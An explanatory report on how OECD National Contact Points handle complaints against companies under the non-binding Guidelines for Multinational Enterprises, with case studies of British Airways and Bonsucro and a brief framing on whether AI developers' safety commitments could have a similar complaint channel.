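# OECD National Contact Points: how complaints against companies work under non-binding standards, and whether AI developers' commitments could have a similar channel

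## The OECD Guidelines and the government offices that hear complaints

The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises on Responsible Business Conduct (the Guidelines) set out what governments recommend that companies do about human rights, pollution, bribery, tax and other matters. The governments of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose member countries are mostly high-income market economies, adopted them in 1976 and last updated them in 2023. Countries outside the OECD can sign up too. Every country that has signed up must run an office called a National Contact Point (NCP), which promotes the Guidelines and hears complaints that a company has not observed them. There are NCPs in 52 countries, according to the OECD's annual report on their work, *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026).

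A company that ignores the Guidelines breaks no law by doing so, even if an NCP criticises it, because observance is "voluntary and not legally enforceable" (OECD, 2023, chapter 1). The governments that adhere to the Guidelines, however, have binding international obligations under the OECD's *Decision of the Council on the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises* (2000). They must set up an NCP, give it staff and money, and let other governments review its work from time to time. Each government may take its own budget into account when funding its NCP, but it must have one. Van 't Foort (2017), in *The History of National Contact Points and the OECD Guidelines*, calls this pairing of non-binding standards with a legally binding mechanism unique.

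Lawyers use the term soft law for standards that governments or companies have written down and endorsed but that no court enforces as law. Binding law also covers much of what is in the Guidelines. A company that bribes an official, for example, commits a crime in most countries, and a court can punish it regardless of the Guidelines. Business at OECD's *The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises on Responsible Business Conduct* (2024), a brochure that explains the system to the employers' federations' own members, describes the Guidelines as "deliberately not legally enforceable". It also tells companies that, although the recommendations are voluntary, governments expect them to follow the recommendations and to have policies consistent with them. It adds that a growing number of laws, trade agreements and public procurement agreements refer to the Guidelines.

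This model is relevant to the safety commitments of AI developers. The companies that build the most capable AI systems have made public promises that, like the Guidelines, courts do not enforce, and most of those promises give outsiders no office to complain to. The Guidelines had much the same gap until 2000, when governments filled it without turning the recommendations into law.

### Whom the Guidelines address and what they cover

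Governments address the Guidelines to multinational enterprises operating "in or from" their territories. The 1976 edition covered only companies operating in the adherents' territories, as van 't Foort notes, and a later edition added companies operating from them. A French clothing company should therefore observe the Guidelines in Bangladesh, which is not an adherent, as well as at home. The Guidelines also cover companies with headquarters outside the adherent countries when they operate in one. The French NCP, for example, handled a complaint about one such company, the fast-fashion retailer Shein, over matters that included its sales in France.

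The Guidelines do not precisely define a multinational enterprise. Ownership may be private, state or mixed, and the recommendations apply to both parent companies and local subsidiaries. Business at OECD reads the 2023 wording as broad enough to include a company with establishments in only one country, if its activities are international. Purely domestic companies face the same expectations wherever the Guidelines are relevant to them, and governments encourage small firms to follow the Guidelines as far as they can.

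Domestic law takes precedence over the Guidelines. Where the two conflict, a company should honour the Guidelines' principles as far as it can without breaking the law. A government's failure to uphold the same standards does not excuse the company, which matters most in countries that seldom enforce their labour or environmental laws.

Two of the eleven chapters set out general principles and policies. The other nine cover disclosure, human rights, employment, the environment, corruption, consumer interests, science and technology, competition, and taxation. The recommendations vary a good deal in precision. The recommendation to "not engage in any act of corruption" leaves little room for argument about what a company should do, while the recommendation to contribute to economic, environmental and social progress leaves that almost entirely open to interpretation.

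### Due diligence, and three ways to be tied to a harm

Most of the practical content hangs on due diligence: the continuing process by which a company finds, prevents, reduces and accounts for the harm connected with its business. In its commentaries on the 2023 text, the OECD (2023) divides the process into six measures. A company

1. builds responsible conduct into its policies and management systems;
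2. identifies and assesses actual and potential harm;
3. stops, prevents or reduces that harm;
4. tracks what its measures achieve;
5. communicates how it has dealt with the harm; and
6. provides remedy, or co-operates in it, where appropriate.

Remedy here means whatever makes good a harm or prevents its repetition, such as compensation, an apology or a changed practice.

Many companies already have a risk department that does something like the first five. But ordinary risk management covers what could hurt the company, while due diligence under the Guidelines must also cover harm the company could cause to other people and the environment. A leak that ruins a village's well belongs in the assessment even if the likely fine is too small to matter to the company's finances. A company should scale its effort to the severity and likelihood of the harm and, if it cannot address everything at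 once, start with the most severe and likely harms. For products and services, it should consider how customers will use them as intended and any misuse it could reasonably foresee. The due diligence recommendation covers every subject in the Guidelines except competition and taxation.

Under the Guidelines, what a company should do about a harm depends on whether it caused the harm, contributed to it, or is directly linked to it through a business relationship. The examples below come from the OECD's 2018 general guidance on due diligence.

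A company causes a harm when its own activities are enough to bring it about. For example, an employer that rejects applicants because they are women causes discrimination. It should stop doing so and remedy the harm already done.

A company can contribute to harm done by somebody else. Suppose a retailer orders goods on a deadline that it knows from earlier orders to be unworkable, and also restricts the factory's use of subcontractors. The factory then makes its staff work excessive overtime, which the retailer has made far more likely. Whether a contribution is substantial enough to count depends partly on how much the company encouraged the harm or raised the risk of it, whether it knew or should have known, and whether anything it did reduced the risk. Minor or trivial contributions do not count. A contributing company should end its own part in the harm, use its leverage, meaning its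 ability to change the conduct of whoever is doing the harm, to reduce what remains, and provide or co-operate in remedy.

A company can be directly linked to a harm that it neither caused nor contributed to. The standard example is an electronics company whose products contain cobalt from a mine that uses child labour. The word "directly" is misleading, because the link can run through a trader and a smelter, and the company needs no contract with the mine. The company should use its leverage to get the harm prevented or reduced, for instance through contract terms, training for suppliers, or joint pressure with other buyers. If it has too little leverage, it should look for ways to gain more. Leaving the relationship is a last resort. The company is not itself responsible for providing a remedy, although it may choose to help provide one.

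The distinction between contributing to harm and being directly linked to it matters because a company shares responsibility for remedy only in the first case. What a company did once it could have known about a risk can matter as much as its place in the chain. The OECD describes an investor with a seat on the board of a steel plant who votes against costly equipment for treating run-off, which then pollutes a community's drinking water. That investor may well have contributed to the pollution. If the investor had studied the risk and supported another way of treating the water, the same shareholding would have looked much less like contribution.

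There is still disagreement about how far due diligence extends to customers. Ingrams, in *The 2023 Update of the OECD Guidelines sets Stronger Standards for Companies*, writes from the perspective of the civil society groups that took part in the negotiations, and reads the new text as extending due diligence "downstream" to those who buy and use a product, including individual consumers. Business at OECD tells its members that relationships with individual consumers are generally not covered. The commentaries partly support both readings. Individual consumers are generally not "business relationships", so a company is not directly linked to what a private buyer does with its product, but the same paragraph adds that a company can contribute to harm that consumers cause. On that wording, a company that sells to the public cannot ignore its customers' conduct altogether, though it is responsible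 only where its own contribution was substantial.

### From 1976 to 2023

The 1976 Guidelines appeared as an annex to the OECD's *Declaration on International Investment and Multinational Enterprises* (1976), which also dealt with how governments should treat foreign investors. As van 't Foort recounts, the OECD's founding convention provides for decisions, recommendations and agreements, all directed at states and international organisations, so none can address a private company. Theo Vogelaar, who chaired the drafting group, worked around this by choosing a declaration, an instrument the convention does not mention, and treating it as a joint statement by governments acting for their own countries. The Netherlands and Sweden wanted binding rules for companies, but the majority sided with the United States, which did not.

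That first edition had seven chapters, including ones on financing, taxation, competition and employment. It had little or nothing on human rights, the environment, consumers or bribery, and it had no complaint procedure. Governments and the advisory bodies for business and trade unions could ask an OECD committee (the forerunner of today's Investment Committee) what the text meant, but the committee could not judge individual companies. It handled real disputes by restating them as hypothetical questions.

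Even this had some effect. In 1977 Badger, the Belgian subsidiary of an American company, ended the contracts of about 250 employees. A tribunal in Antwerp declared it bankrupt, and it could not pay the compensation it owed them. Its parent, Badger Inc., refused to pay in its place. At the trade unions' urging, the dispute went to both a court in Antwerp and the committee. After consultations with the committee, the parties settled. Badger Inc. agreed to compensate 198 of the employees and to pay up to 120 million Belgian francs, although van 't Foort thinks it most likely had no liability under the law of the time. This was the first successful use of the Guidelines against a company, but it is hard to say how much they contributed to the settlement because the lawsuit was running at the same time.

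NCPs were created in 1984 to promote the Guidelines. They had no legal status at first, and van 't Foort describes them as dormant through the 1980s and 1990s.

With the revision of 2000 and the Council's Decision of 27 June that year, NCPs acquired the job of helping to resolve complaints about individual companies, officially called "specific instances". According to an OECD report on the first fifteen years of this work (OECD 2016), the same revision introduced the first detailed guidance on how NCPs should carry out their functions. In outline, the office decides whether a complaint deserves further examination, offers to help the parties reach an agreement, and publishes a statement at the end. As before the revision, the international committee may still clarify the text but may not reach conclusions about a company's conduct, so any such conclusion has to come from a national office.

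In 2011 governments added a human rights chapter to the Guidelines, aligned with the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, the UN's standard on what states and companies owe to people whom business harms. People could then complain to NCPs about breaches of expectations that other international bodies had developed. Complainants quickly began using the chapter and cited it more than any other until 2025, when the general policies chapter, which contains the due diligence provisions, overtook it.

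The 2023 update to the Guidelines took nearly three years to negotiate and required consensus among the 51 governments that then adhered to them. Companies should now align with internationally agreed goals on climate, which Ingrams regards as arguably the most important change. The 2011 text expressly excluded science and technology from due diligence, but the new text covers the development, financing, sale, licensing, trade and use of technology, as well as the gathering and use of data. The OECD built on this in February 2026 by adopting separate due diligence guidance for AI. The 2023 update also added protection against reprisals for people who raise concerns about a company, and extended due diligence to all forms of corruption.

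Governments also tightened the rules for their own offices, though less than critics had hoped. Peer reviews of NCPs, voluntary since 2009, became mandatory. NCPs gained a formal route for asking the OECD how to interpret the Guidelines in a pending case, and clearer instructions on following up after a case closes. Ingrams objects that most of the improved procedures are examples of good practice that governments need not follow, and that the technology chapter is patchy and gives too little attention to frontier technologies. The Decision's wording supports her first point on the power that complainants tend to care about most. An NCP may state whether a company observed the Guidelines, but only "at its own discretion", and only if national law and the office's own procedures allow it. A government can therefore meet its obligations even if its office never publishes such findings.

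## How a complaint is handled, from filing to follow-up

An NCP handles a complaint in five steps, set out in the Procedures that governments attached to the Council's Decision in 2023. The time limits in the OECD's commentaries are only targets. An NCP should try to finish within 12 months of receiving a complaint, or 14 if several NCPs must first agree on which will lead, but the average in 2025 was about 29 months.

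| Step | What the NCP does | What comes out | Target time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Agrees with any other NCPs concerned on who leads | A lead NCP, sometimes with supporting NCPs | 2 months |
| Initial assessment | Decides whether the issues deserve further examination | Full or partial acceptance, or a public statement rejecting the complaint | 3 months |
| Good offices | Offers to help the parties agree, usually by mediation | A full agreement, a partial one or none | Set in consultation with the parties |
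| Conclusion | Writes up the result | A final statement, usually with recommendations | 3 months after the procedure ends |
| Follow-up | Asks what has happened since | A follow-up statement | Set in consultation with the parties |

### Who may complain, and to which office

Anyone with an interest in the matter may complain, from any country, and NCPs charge no fee. Complainants include workers, villagers, trade unions and NGOs, and two members of the French parliament brought the complaint against Shein. People can also complain about harm they expect from a planned project, according to *National Contact Point complaints*, a guide for complainants by OECD Watch, the network that represents NGOs at the OECD. OECD Watch advises complainants to bring a few well-documented claims rather than many weak ones.

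Under the "in or from" rule, NCPs can handle a complaint only if the harm arises in an adherent country or the company has its headquarters in one. Cambodia, for example, has no NCP, but Cambodian villagers can complain to the British NCP about a British company. In a quarter of the 56 cases that NCPs closed in 2025, the company was headquartered in an adherent country but the harm arose in a non-adherent country. In such cases, the NCP can question the company's management and ask embassies for information, though the OECD warns that it may not get all the facts or bring everyone involved together.

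When a company is headquartered in one adherent country and the harm occurs in another, at least two NCPs could take the case. As a general rule, the NCP of the country where the issues arose leads, but in practice the headquarters NCP usually does. It led 67% of the 15 such cases closed in 2025, up from 57% the year before, according to the OECD's annual report. The OECD explains that NCPs and parties often want the company to change its due diligence policy, which is a decision for headquarters. OECD Watch adds that a bad decision at headquarters can itself be the issue, which would make the headquarters country the place where the issue arose.

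NCPs should consult the parties before moving a case to another country. If the NCPs cannot agree on which of them should lead, the one that received the complaint makes the final decision.

This choice can affect the outcome because the lead NCP applies its own rules of procedure. Some NCPs publish findings about a company's conduct and others never do. Some will examine a complaint even if the company refuses to take part. OECD Watch therefore tells complainants to compare the NCPs before they file.

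### What a complaint must show to be accepted

The lead NCP consults both sides and then makes its initial assessment. The OECD's commentaries give six criteria for it to take into account:

1. the identity of the complainant and its interest in the matter;
2. whether the issue is material, meaning relevant to the implementation of the Guidelines, and substantiated, meaning "supported by sufficient and credible information";
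3. whether the Guidelines cover the company;
4. whether there seems to be a link between the company's activities and the issue;
5. how far the applicable law or parallel proceedings limit what the NCP can do to resolve the issue or further the Guidelines; and
6. whether examining the issue would contribute to the purposes and effectiveness of the Guidelines.

A complaint needs much less than proof to be accepted. OECD Watch describes the standard as plausibility, and the UK NCP, a team of officials in the British trade department, asks whether the allegations "appear credible" on the information available. When an NCP accepts a complaint, it makes no finding about the company, and it can accept some claims and reject others. If it rejects the whole complaint, it must publish its reasons, but it may leave out a party's name if naming it would be unfair. Nearly half of the cases closed in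 2025 ended at this step.

OECD Watch argues that NCPs should apply only these six criteria. In its view, an NCP should not require complainants to try other remedies first, set a deadline for complaining about old harms, or reject a complaint because the company will not engage. The OECD itself only tells NCPs to take the six criteria into account, without saying that the list is complete. The sixth criterion is also broad enough to cover many reasons for refusing a complaint.

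### The complaint against British Airways

In March 2026 the UK NCP published *Initial assessment* (2026), its decision on a complaint against British Airways. Possible, a British climate charity, had complained in November 2023 that more than 20 of the airline's public statements misled people about its efforts to reduce its environmental impact. The charity wanted the airline to withdraw the statements, publish corrections and make no similar claims in future. British Airways replied that the statements were accurate, that Possible had taken them out of context, and that the complaint was really about the airline industry and government policy.

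Five of the six criteria caused little difficulty. The complainant, Possible, campaigns to cut carbon emissions, so it had an interest in the matter. British Airways flies to many countries and belongs to a group registered in Spain, so the Guidelines cover it. The airline was clearly linked to the issue because it had made the statements itself. Nobody identified any parallel proceedings. British Airways argued that it had complied with consumer law, but the NCP noted that obeying the law is not necessarily the same as observing the Guidelines. The NCP also thought a dialogue could improve the environmental information companies give the public.

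Most of the NCP's reasoning concerned the remaining criterion, whether each claim was material and substantiated. British Airways had written that it had "a long history of managing and reducing our carbon emissions". Possible cited the airline's own reports, which showed total emissions rising over time except around the financial crisis and the pandemic. The airline answered that it had been the first to report its emissions, more than 20 years earlier, and had joined the UK's emissions trading scheme in 2003. The NCP accepted Possible's claim under the recommendation not to mislead consumers, but rejected it under the recommendation to give the public adequate environmental information, because the airline appeared to have published its total emissions.

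The airline had also described its new aircraft as up to 40% more fuel-efficient than those they replaced. Possible alleged that British Airways had retired the old ones to save money. The NCP rejected this claim because Possible had not shown that the airline wasn't also trying to cut emissions. It accepted the claim that British Airways had failed to mention its poor environmental performance relative to other airlines, which Possible had supported with research by a consumer organisation. It rejected a further claim, about lobbying against a plan to show customers the emissions of their flights. The lobbying was a response to a government consultation, which the NCP did not think the Guidelines cover, and it came from the airline's parent company rather than the airline itself.

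The NCP rejected all of Possible's allegations about carbon credits. British Airways had removed the words "carbon neutral" from its website before the complaint arrived, and it told customers there that their flights would still generate emissions. The NCP also rejected the allegations about "sustainable aviation fuel". It summarized each side's arguments about the term but gave no further reason for its decision.

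On carbon credits, the NCP weighed British Airways' evidence against that of the charity, Possible, which is more than a test of plausibility requires. OECD Watch argues that NCPs should not analyse evidence in depth at this stage, and the decision shows how doing so can hurt complainants, because Possible cannot now enter mediation over carbon credits. But accepting those claims would have meant asking the airline to negotiate over wording it had already withdrawn.

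The decision also took nearly 28 months from the date of the complaint. British Airways had responded by March 2024, but the NCP did not share a draft with the parties until December 2025, and it could offer mediation only when it published the decision. By then many of the disputed statements were so old that the NCP had to judge them by the 2011 text of the Guidelines. It applied the 2023 text only to a statement that was still on the airline's website when the complaint arrived.

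### When the same dispute is in court

People who complain to an NCP may also be suing or have complained to another body. The OECD calls these other cases parallel proceedings if they concern the same or closely related issues and could influence the complaint. They do not bar an NCP from helping. The NCP should consider whether its good offices could help, and whether they would seriously prejudice either party in the other proceedings or put someone in contempt of court. It may choose to accept only part of the complaint, suspend its work until the other proceedings end, or consult the court.

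Complainants have several reasons to pursue both a lawsuit and an NCP complaint. OECD Watch says that a lawsuit may stall for years, a court may be corrupt, and the Guidelines cover issues that the country's law does not. Mediation can also produce an apology or a change of practice that a court could not order. According to OECD Watch, many NCPs have automatically dismissed complaints on learning of parallel proceedings, although under the Procedures they should not.

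A company may worry that what the NCP publishes will affect a related lawsuit. Bonsucro, a London-based sugar certification body, raised this objection after the UK NCP had examined a complaint about its dealings with a Thai member, Mitr Phol. Mitr Phol was facing a lawsuit in Thailand, and Bonsucro argued that the NCP should have investigated whether its final statement could harm that case. A UK NCP review panel disagreed, because the office's rules left it to the parties to request a suspension and Bonsucro had never requested one. The panel still advised the NCP to reconsider those rules, because a complaint can affect companies that it does not name.

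Bonsucro's concern was reasonable. The UK NCP cannot compel anyone to hand over documents, and it may publish a view on facts that a court has yet to decide. Suspending a complaint avoids this, but it leaves the complainants waiting for the court, and they may have gone to the NCP because the court was slow.

### Mediation and what may be said in public

If the NCP accepts a complaint, it must offer its good offices, which means helping the parties reach an agreement. It may act as the mediator or bring in a professional one. It should also explain what the Guidelines recommend, because the agreement has to be compatible with them.

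Nobody has to take part in mediation. The OECD expects those who do to act in good faith, which includes answering on time, not misrepresenting the dispute in public, not threatening or punishing anyone involved, and genuinely looking for a solution. OECD Watch says that mediation should last about six months but has often lasted much longer. It can fail because the company declines, one side withdraws or the talks end without agreement. The parties may also fail to agree on the terms for holding it, as happened between Uber and an alliance of its drivers in a Dutch case.

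The NCP should generally share each side's relevant facts and arguments with the other and, as far as possible, avoid basing important parts of its decision on anything only one side has seen. But a party can ask the NCP to withhold sensitive material, such as a trade secret or the name of someone who might suffer reprisals.

Either side may say publicly that the complaint exists, unless they and the NCP have agreed otherwise, and the OECD encourages NCPs to let complainants publish their original submission. But neither side may reveal information that the other side, the NCP or a mediator shared during the proceedings. This applies even after the case closes, unless whoever shared the information consents, it is already public, or national law requires its release.

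Complainants often want to keep campaigning while their complaint is being handled. According to OECD Watch, some NCPs discourage this because they think it makes companies less willing to talk, and some treat any public comment as a breach of confidentiality or good faith and may dismiss the complaint. In OECD Watch's experience, publicity gives a company a reason to take part, which partly offsets the complainants' weaker position. OECD Watch also wants people who represent a large community to be free to tell that community how the talks are going.

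The 2023 rules favour OECD Watch on the main point, since complainants can campaign with their own evidence without revealing anything said in mediation. Companies still have good reason to insist on confidentiality in the talks, because they are unlikely to make offers they expect to see published. The NCP also benefits from confidentiality, because it cannot demand documents and depends on what the parties are willing to show it. The UK NCP has said that parties are unlikely to share sensitive information when they have little trust in each other.

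### The final statement and what comes after

The NCP publishes a final statement whatever the outcome. Parties that reach an agreement decide how much of it to make public, so outsiders may learn that they settled but not the terms. If there is no agreement, the OECD's Procedures require the NCP to explain why it accepted the complaint, what it did to help and how far each party engaged. The NCP should also make recommendations where relevant, and it may add a determination, which is a finding on whether the company observed the Guidelines. Both parties should have a chance to comment on a draft, but the NCP decides whether to change it.

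A government, OECD Watch, or the advisory body for business or trade unions can ask the OECD's Investment Committee whether an NCP handled a case properly, but the committee cannot judge the company on appeal. Individual complainants and companies cannot make this request. The committee answers by consensus, and the government whose NCP is in question is expected to join that consensus except in exceptional circumstances.

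If the NCP intends to follow up, it should give a deadline in the final statement. It then asks the parties for updates, or meets them, and should publish what it learns. In many cases, the planned follow-up doesn't seem to happen. NCPs had planned follow-up for 16 of the cases they concluded in 2024, but in 2025 they reported following up on recommendations in only six.

### Three NGOs against Bonsucro

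Bonsucro is a non-profit company that promotes sustainable sugarcane. Its members pay a fee and promise to follow its code of conduct, and it hears complaints about them. Bonsucro therefore administers voluntary standards itself, and the complaint against it was about how it had treated one of its members.

The dispute began in 2008, when Cambodia granted 70-year land concessions to three companies connected to Mitr Phol. Families lost homes, livestock and crops when they were driven from their land to make way for sugar plantations. Mitr Phol joined Bonsucro in 2010. In January 2011 LICADHO, a Cambodian human rights organisation, and another NGO complained to Bonsucro about the evictions. Mitr Phol left Bonsucro later that year without responding. Bonsucro told the complainants that Mitr Phol would have to engage with the complaint before it could rejoin.

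But in 2015 Bonsucro readmitted Mitr Phol without looking at the complaint again. That October, Thailand's National Human Rights Commission found that Mitr Phol should compensate the families. Two weeks later, according to the complainants, Bonsucro gave the company a sustainability award. In 2016 the NGOs filed an amended complaint with Bonsucro, which dismissed it in November 2018.

On 11 March 2019, the Cambodian groups LICADHO and Equitable Cambodia and the American group Inclusive Development International filed a complaint with the UK NCP. Their submission, Inclusive Development International's *Specific instance under the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises* (2019), alleged that Bonsucro had readmitted Mitr Phol without adequate due diligence and had failed to use its leverage over the company. It also alleged that Bonsucro lacked a proper human rights policy and an effective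 way of handling complaints.

**Coordination.** Cambodia does not adhere to the OECD Guidelines, so it had no NCP to lead the case. The UK NCP took it because Bonsucro is based in London.

**Initial assessment.** The UK NCP accepted the complaint after six and a half months. According to the UK NCP's *Initial assessment* (2019), Bonsucro had raised several objections:

- Bonsucro said that the complainants were using it to get at Mitr Phol. The NCP replied that the Guidelines cover harm linked to a company through a business relationship.
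- The evictions took place before the Guidelines had a human rights chapter. The NCP held that a company may still have to address an earlier harm if it knew of the harm after the chapter took effect in 2011.
- The case in Thailand overlapped with the complaint. The NCP said that it could accept the complaint because acceptance was not a finding against Bonsucro. This dealt with the objection only for the time being, since a finding could follow and eventually did.

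The UK NCP also had to decide whether Bonsucro, a membership body, counts as a multinational enterprise. It held that Bonsucro does, because it is a company with member organisations in more than one country. The complainants had cited a precedent in which the Swiss NCP accepted a complaint against the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil because it considered that body's purpose and activities commercial. Bonsucro denied that the two organisations were comparable. The UK NCP considered the Swiss case relevant but noted differences.

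**Good offices.** Both sides accepted mediation, which took place by video and telephone because they were based far from each other. They first met the mediator in January 2020. In May the mediator reported that they would not reach an agreement, and the NCP began to examine the complaint.

**Conclusion.** In its *Final statement*, the UK NCP determined that Bonsucro had breached the Guidelines on due diligence and leverage when it readmitted Mitr Phol. The NCP reasoned that membership fees, paid in return for the benefits of Bonsucro's brand, created a business relationship that directly linked Bonsucro to the harm done by Mitr Phol's subsidiaries. Bonsucro could not have prevented evictions that happened before Mitr Phol joined, but in 2015 it could have either refused to readmit the company or imposed conditions on its return. Bonsucro said it had been satisfied with the steps Mitr Phol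 had taken, but gave the NCP no evidence of them or of its own checks. It also cited its small size, with five staff and an income of £680,000 in 2011. The NCP replied that most enterprises can do basic desk research.

The complainants did not win on everything. The NCP found no breach of the recommendation on remedy, because Bonsucro had neither caused nor contributed to the evictions. It also found that Bonsucro's human rights policy met the Guidelines, but it examined only the code of conduct adopted in 2020, not the older code that the complaint was about. This rewarded Bonsucro for improving, but it left the complainants without an answer on whether the old policy had been good enough. The NCP made only a general recommendation to Bonsucro, to keep improving its internal processes so that it upheld the highest levels of due diligence on its members. It also told other bodies of this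 kind to check companies properly before admitting them.

The NCP had completed its statement in June 2021, but both sides then asked for a review of how it had handled the case. Bonsucro alleged, among other things, that the findings were not based on evidence and that the NCP appeared biased. The complainants objected to late changes to the statement and to how the NCP had shared information. The review panel found missed deadlines and inconsistent sharing of evidence, partly because of staff turnover, but saw no sign that these problems had affected the outcome.

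The NCP published the statement on 11 January 2022. Bonsucro's *Response to final statement from NCP on complaint under OECD Guidelines* (2022), issued ten days later, refers to the Guidelines as "voluntary standards". In LICADHO's *Sustainable sugar group Bonsucro ignored rights abuses by member, UK body finds*, the director of Equitable Cambodia called the decision a vindication but said the work would go on until Mitr Phol compensated the families.

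**Follow-up.** According to its *Follow-up statement*, the UK NCP began the follow-up in March 2023 and asked Bonsucro for more information in September 2024. The OECD's annual report gives September 2024 as the date the NCP contacted the parties. In the first round, Bonsucro described new procedures for checking its members. Inclusive Development International replied that nothing had changed for the families, although it credited Bonsucro with consulting it about another company that wanted to join.

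In its second reply, in October 2024, Bonsucro said it was keeping Mitr Phol's membership under review and had encouraged other members that did business with the company to use their influence. It also pointed out that, under its code, a member could be expelled for failing to provide remedy or co-operate in it.

The parties met outside the NCP process in January 2025 and resolved the claim against Mitr Phol in February. The NCP did not publish the terms. Inclusive Development International called the outcome satisfactory and acknowledged that Bonsucro had used its leverage to help bring it about, but regretted that Bonsucro had not been more active earlier.

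The NCP probably contributed to the settlement, but it is hard to say how much. The complainants credited Bonsucro's use of its leverage, which the NCP had found missing in 2022, and the talks took place four months after the NCP renewed its questions. But the settlement came nearly six years after the complaint and after years of litigation against Mitr Phol in Thailand. In January 2022 a US court had also ordered Coca-Cola to release findings from an investigation into its sugar supplier, at the request of Inclusive Development International on behalf of the plaintiffs in the Thai case. The families might have waited much longer if the complaint had been their only means of pressure.

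## How contact points are organised, staffed and reviewed

Governments may choose how to organise their NCPs. The British one is a team of officials in one ministry, but others take different forms. The OECD's annual report for 2025 sorts the 52 offices into five types.

| Type | Who makes up the NCP | Number in 2025 | An NCP that fits the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agency | One official, or several from the same service of one ministry | 20 | United Kingdom |
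| Inter-agency | Representatives of several ministries or agencies | 11 | Canada |
| Multipartite | Officials together with representatives of outside groups, such as business and trade unions | 14 | France |
| Expert-based | Experts from outside government, whom the government appoints | 4 | Norway |
| Hybrid | Elements of several types | 3 | Mauritius |

Canada's NCP is a committee of eight federal departments, chaired by Global Affairs Canada, the ministry for foreign affairs and trade. The NCP's *National Contact Point annual report 2022* presents this mix as a source of wide expertise. In France, representatives of employers and trade unions sit on the NCP alongside officials. Norway also appoints people from outside government. A notice archived on the website of Canada's NCP (2012) names the Norwegian chair at the time as Hans Petter Graver, dean of law at the University of Oslo.

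Mauritius, which joined in 2024, splits the work between three groups, according to the OECD's annual report for 2024, *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct in a changing landscape*. Four officers of the country's Economic Development Board promote the Guidelines. A panel with members from government, business, trade unions and civil society gives advice. A separate panel of at least three people with expertise in law and dispute resolution handles complaints.

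### Trade ministries that hear complaints about exporters

Many NCPs are in a ministry whose main job is to help the country's companies sell and invest abroad. If that ministry also hears complaints about those companies, the same senior officials are responsible for both tasks, and criticising an exporter can make it harder to promote that company. *Canada's National Contact Point for the OECD Guidelines* (Coumans, 2025), a critical brief for the campaign group MiningWatch Canada, cites OECD Watch's finding that at least 11 NCPs are outside ministries focused on economics, trade or investment, so as many as 41 may be inside one.

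Canada's NCP is among them. Its chair is usually a director general from the trade and investment side of Global Affairs Canada, which promotes and protects Canadian investment overseas. The NCP has received 32 complaints since 2000, and Coumans counts 23 of them against Canadian mining multinationals. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights reported in 2018 that people it spoke to thought the NCP might not be fully independent because of the ministry it was in. The Working Group did not show that the NCP had favoured companies. But it also heard that this lack of confidence might have reduced the number of complaints, which could happen even if the doubts were mistaken.

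Advisory bodies are the most common response. In 2025, 36 NCPs had at least one, including 16 of the 20 single-agency offices. In total, 44 NCPs included outside groups, either as members or through an advisory body. Businesses were represented in 43 countries and trade unions in 41, but civil society in only 33. Canada's NCP, for example, regularly consults the Canadian Chamber of Commerce and two union federations, but it has not given any civil society group the same standing, despite what Coumans describes as repeated requests.

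An advisory body can question how an NCP works but does not normally decide complaints. Appointing independent experts to handle complaints goes further. In 2017 the foreign investment division of Australia's Treasury commissioned an independent review of the Australian NCP's structure and its place in government. OECD Watch (2017) made a submission to the review. The Treasury responded with an independent examiner for complaints, a new advisory body and a commitment on resources, according to the extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Treasury Department's formal response to 2017 OECD National Contact Point Independent Review* (2018). Australia now has a roster of independent examiners. Coumans also names Denmark, Lithuania, the Netherlands and Norway as countries whose NCPs have independent structures.

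This removes the most direct conflict of interest, because the person who assesses the complaint no longer works for the ministry that promotes the company. The government still chooses the experts and sets their budget. Independence also gives them no more power over companies. Like the British NCP, the Australian, Dutch and Norwegian NCPs may investigate a complaint, but none of them can compel anyone to give evidence.

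### Staff and caseload

The 52 NCPs had the equivalent of 93 full-time staff in 2025, up from 83 the year before. The average was 1.79 per NCP, with a range from 0.1 to 7. In 38% of NCPs, staffing totalled one full-time post or less.

Half of the NCPs reported staff turnover in 2025, down from 65% in 2023, and a quarter of all staff were new to their roles. When a complaint runs for more than two years, the official who opened it can easily leave before it ends. Turnover contributed to the UK NCP's lapses in the Bonsucro case, although the UK has one of the better-staffed offices. If an NCP has a single part-time official and that person leaves, there may be nobody left who knows the file.

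The caseload is uneven. Five NCPs received 52% of the 120 new complaints in 2025. From 2023 to 2025, four NCPs received more than 20 complaints each, while over half received two or fewer. The OECD's report for 2024 listed 14 NCPs that had never received a complaint. Two of those, in Croatia and Egypt, received their first in 2025. The number of NCPs with at least one new complaint rose from 17 to 32 that year. Individuals filed most of the new complaints, and NCPs have since asked for help with individual labour disputes and with complaints generated by AI.

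Some of this concentration is expected, because countries with many multinationals attract more complaints. But staffing has not followed the caseload closely. Germany's NCP received 9% of all complaints from 2023 to 2025 and had between one and two full-time posts in 2025. Sweden's received 4% and had less than one post. Portugal's had more than three posts but received no complaints in those three years. Its staff can still promote the Guidelines, as they did in 2025 with a series of video tutorials, but they have had no new cases to learn from.

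### What every NCP should achieve

The OECD lets governments choose how to organise their NCPs, but it holds all of them to the same effectiveness criteria. An NCP should be accessible, transparent, accountable, and visible to companies and possible complainants. It should also treat the parties impartially and equitably, handle complaints predictably, and act compatibly with the Guidelines. Under the earlier rules, which the OECD (2019) set out in its peer review of Canada's NCP, only the first four were core criteria. The others were recommendations for handling complaints.

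Functional equivalence means that all NCPs should meet these criteria to an equivalent degree. The OECD's *Action Plan to Strengthen National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct 2025-2027* (2025) treats the criteria as a minimum and explains that when some NCPs fall below it, people in those countries lose access to the complaint procedure, and complainants take their cases to stronger NCPs, whose workload grows. A complainant may have no other office to go to if the company's home NCP barely functions and the harm took place in a country without an NCP.

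Equivalence also leaves room for large differences. In the Procedures, "will" marks an expectation, "should" a recommendation, and "may" or "can" guidance. The OECD's main objective is for every NCP to meet the expectations. Determinations are optional, so two NCPs can meet every expectation even if only one of them issues the public findings that some complainants want.

NCPs' rules for handling complaints are converging. In October 2024, only 18 of the 52 NCPs (35%) had published rules that matched the 2023 Procedures. By the end of 2025, 73% said theirs matched, although three still had no published rules.

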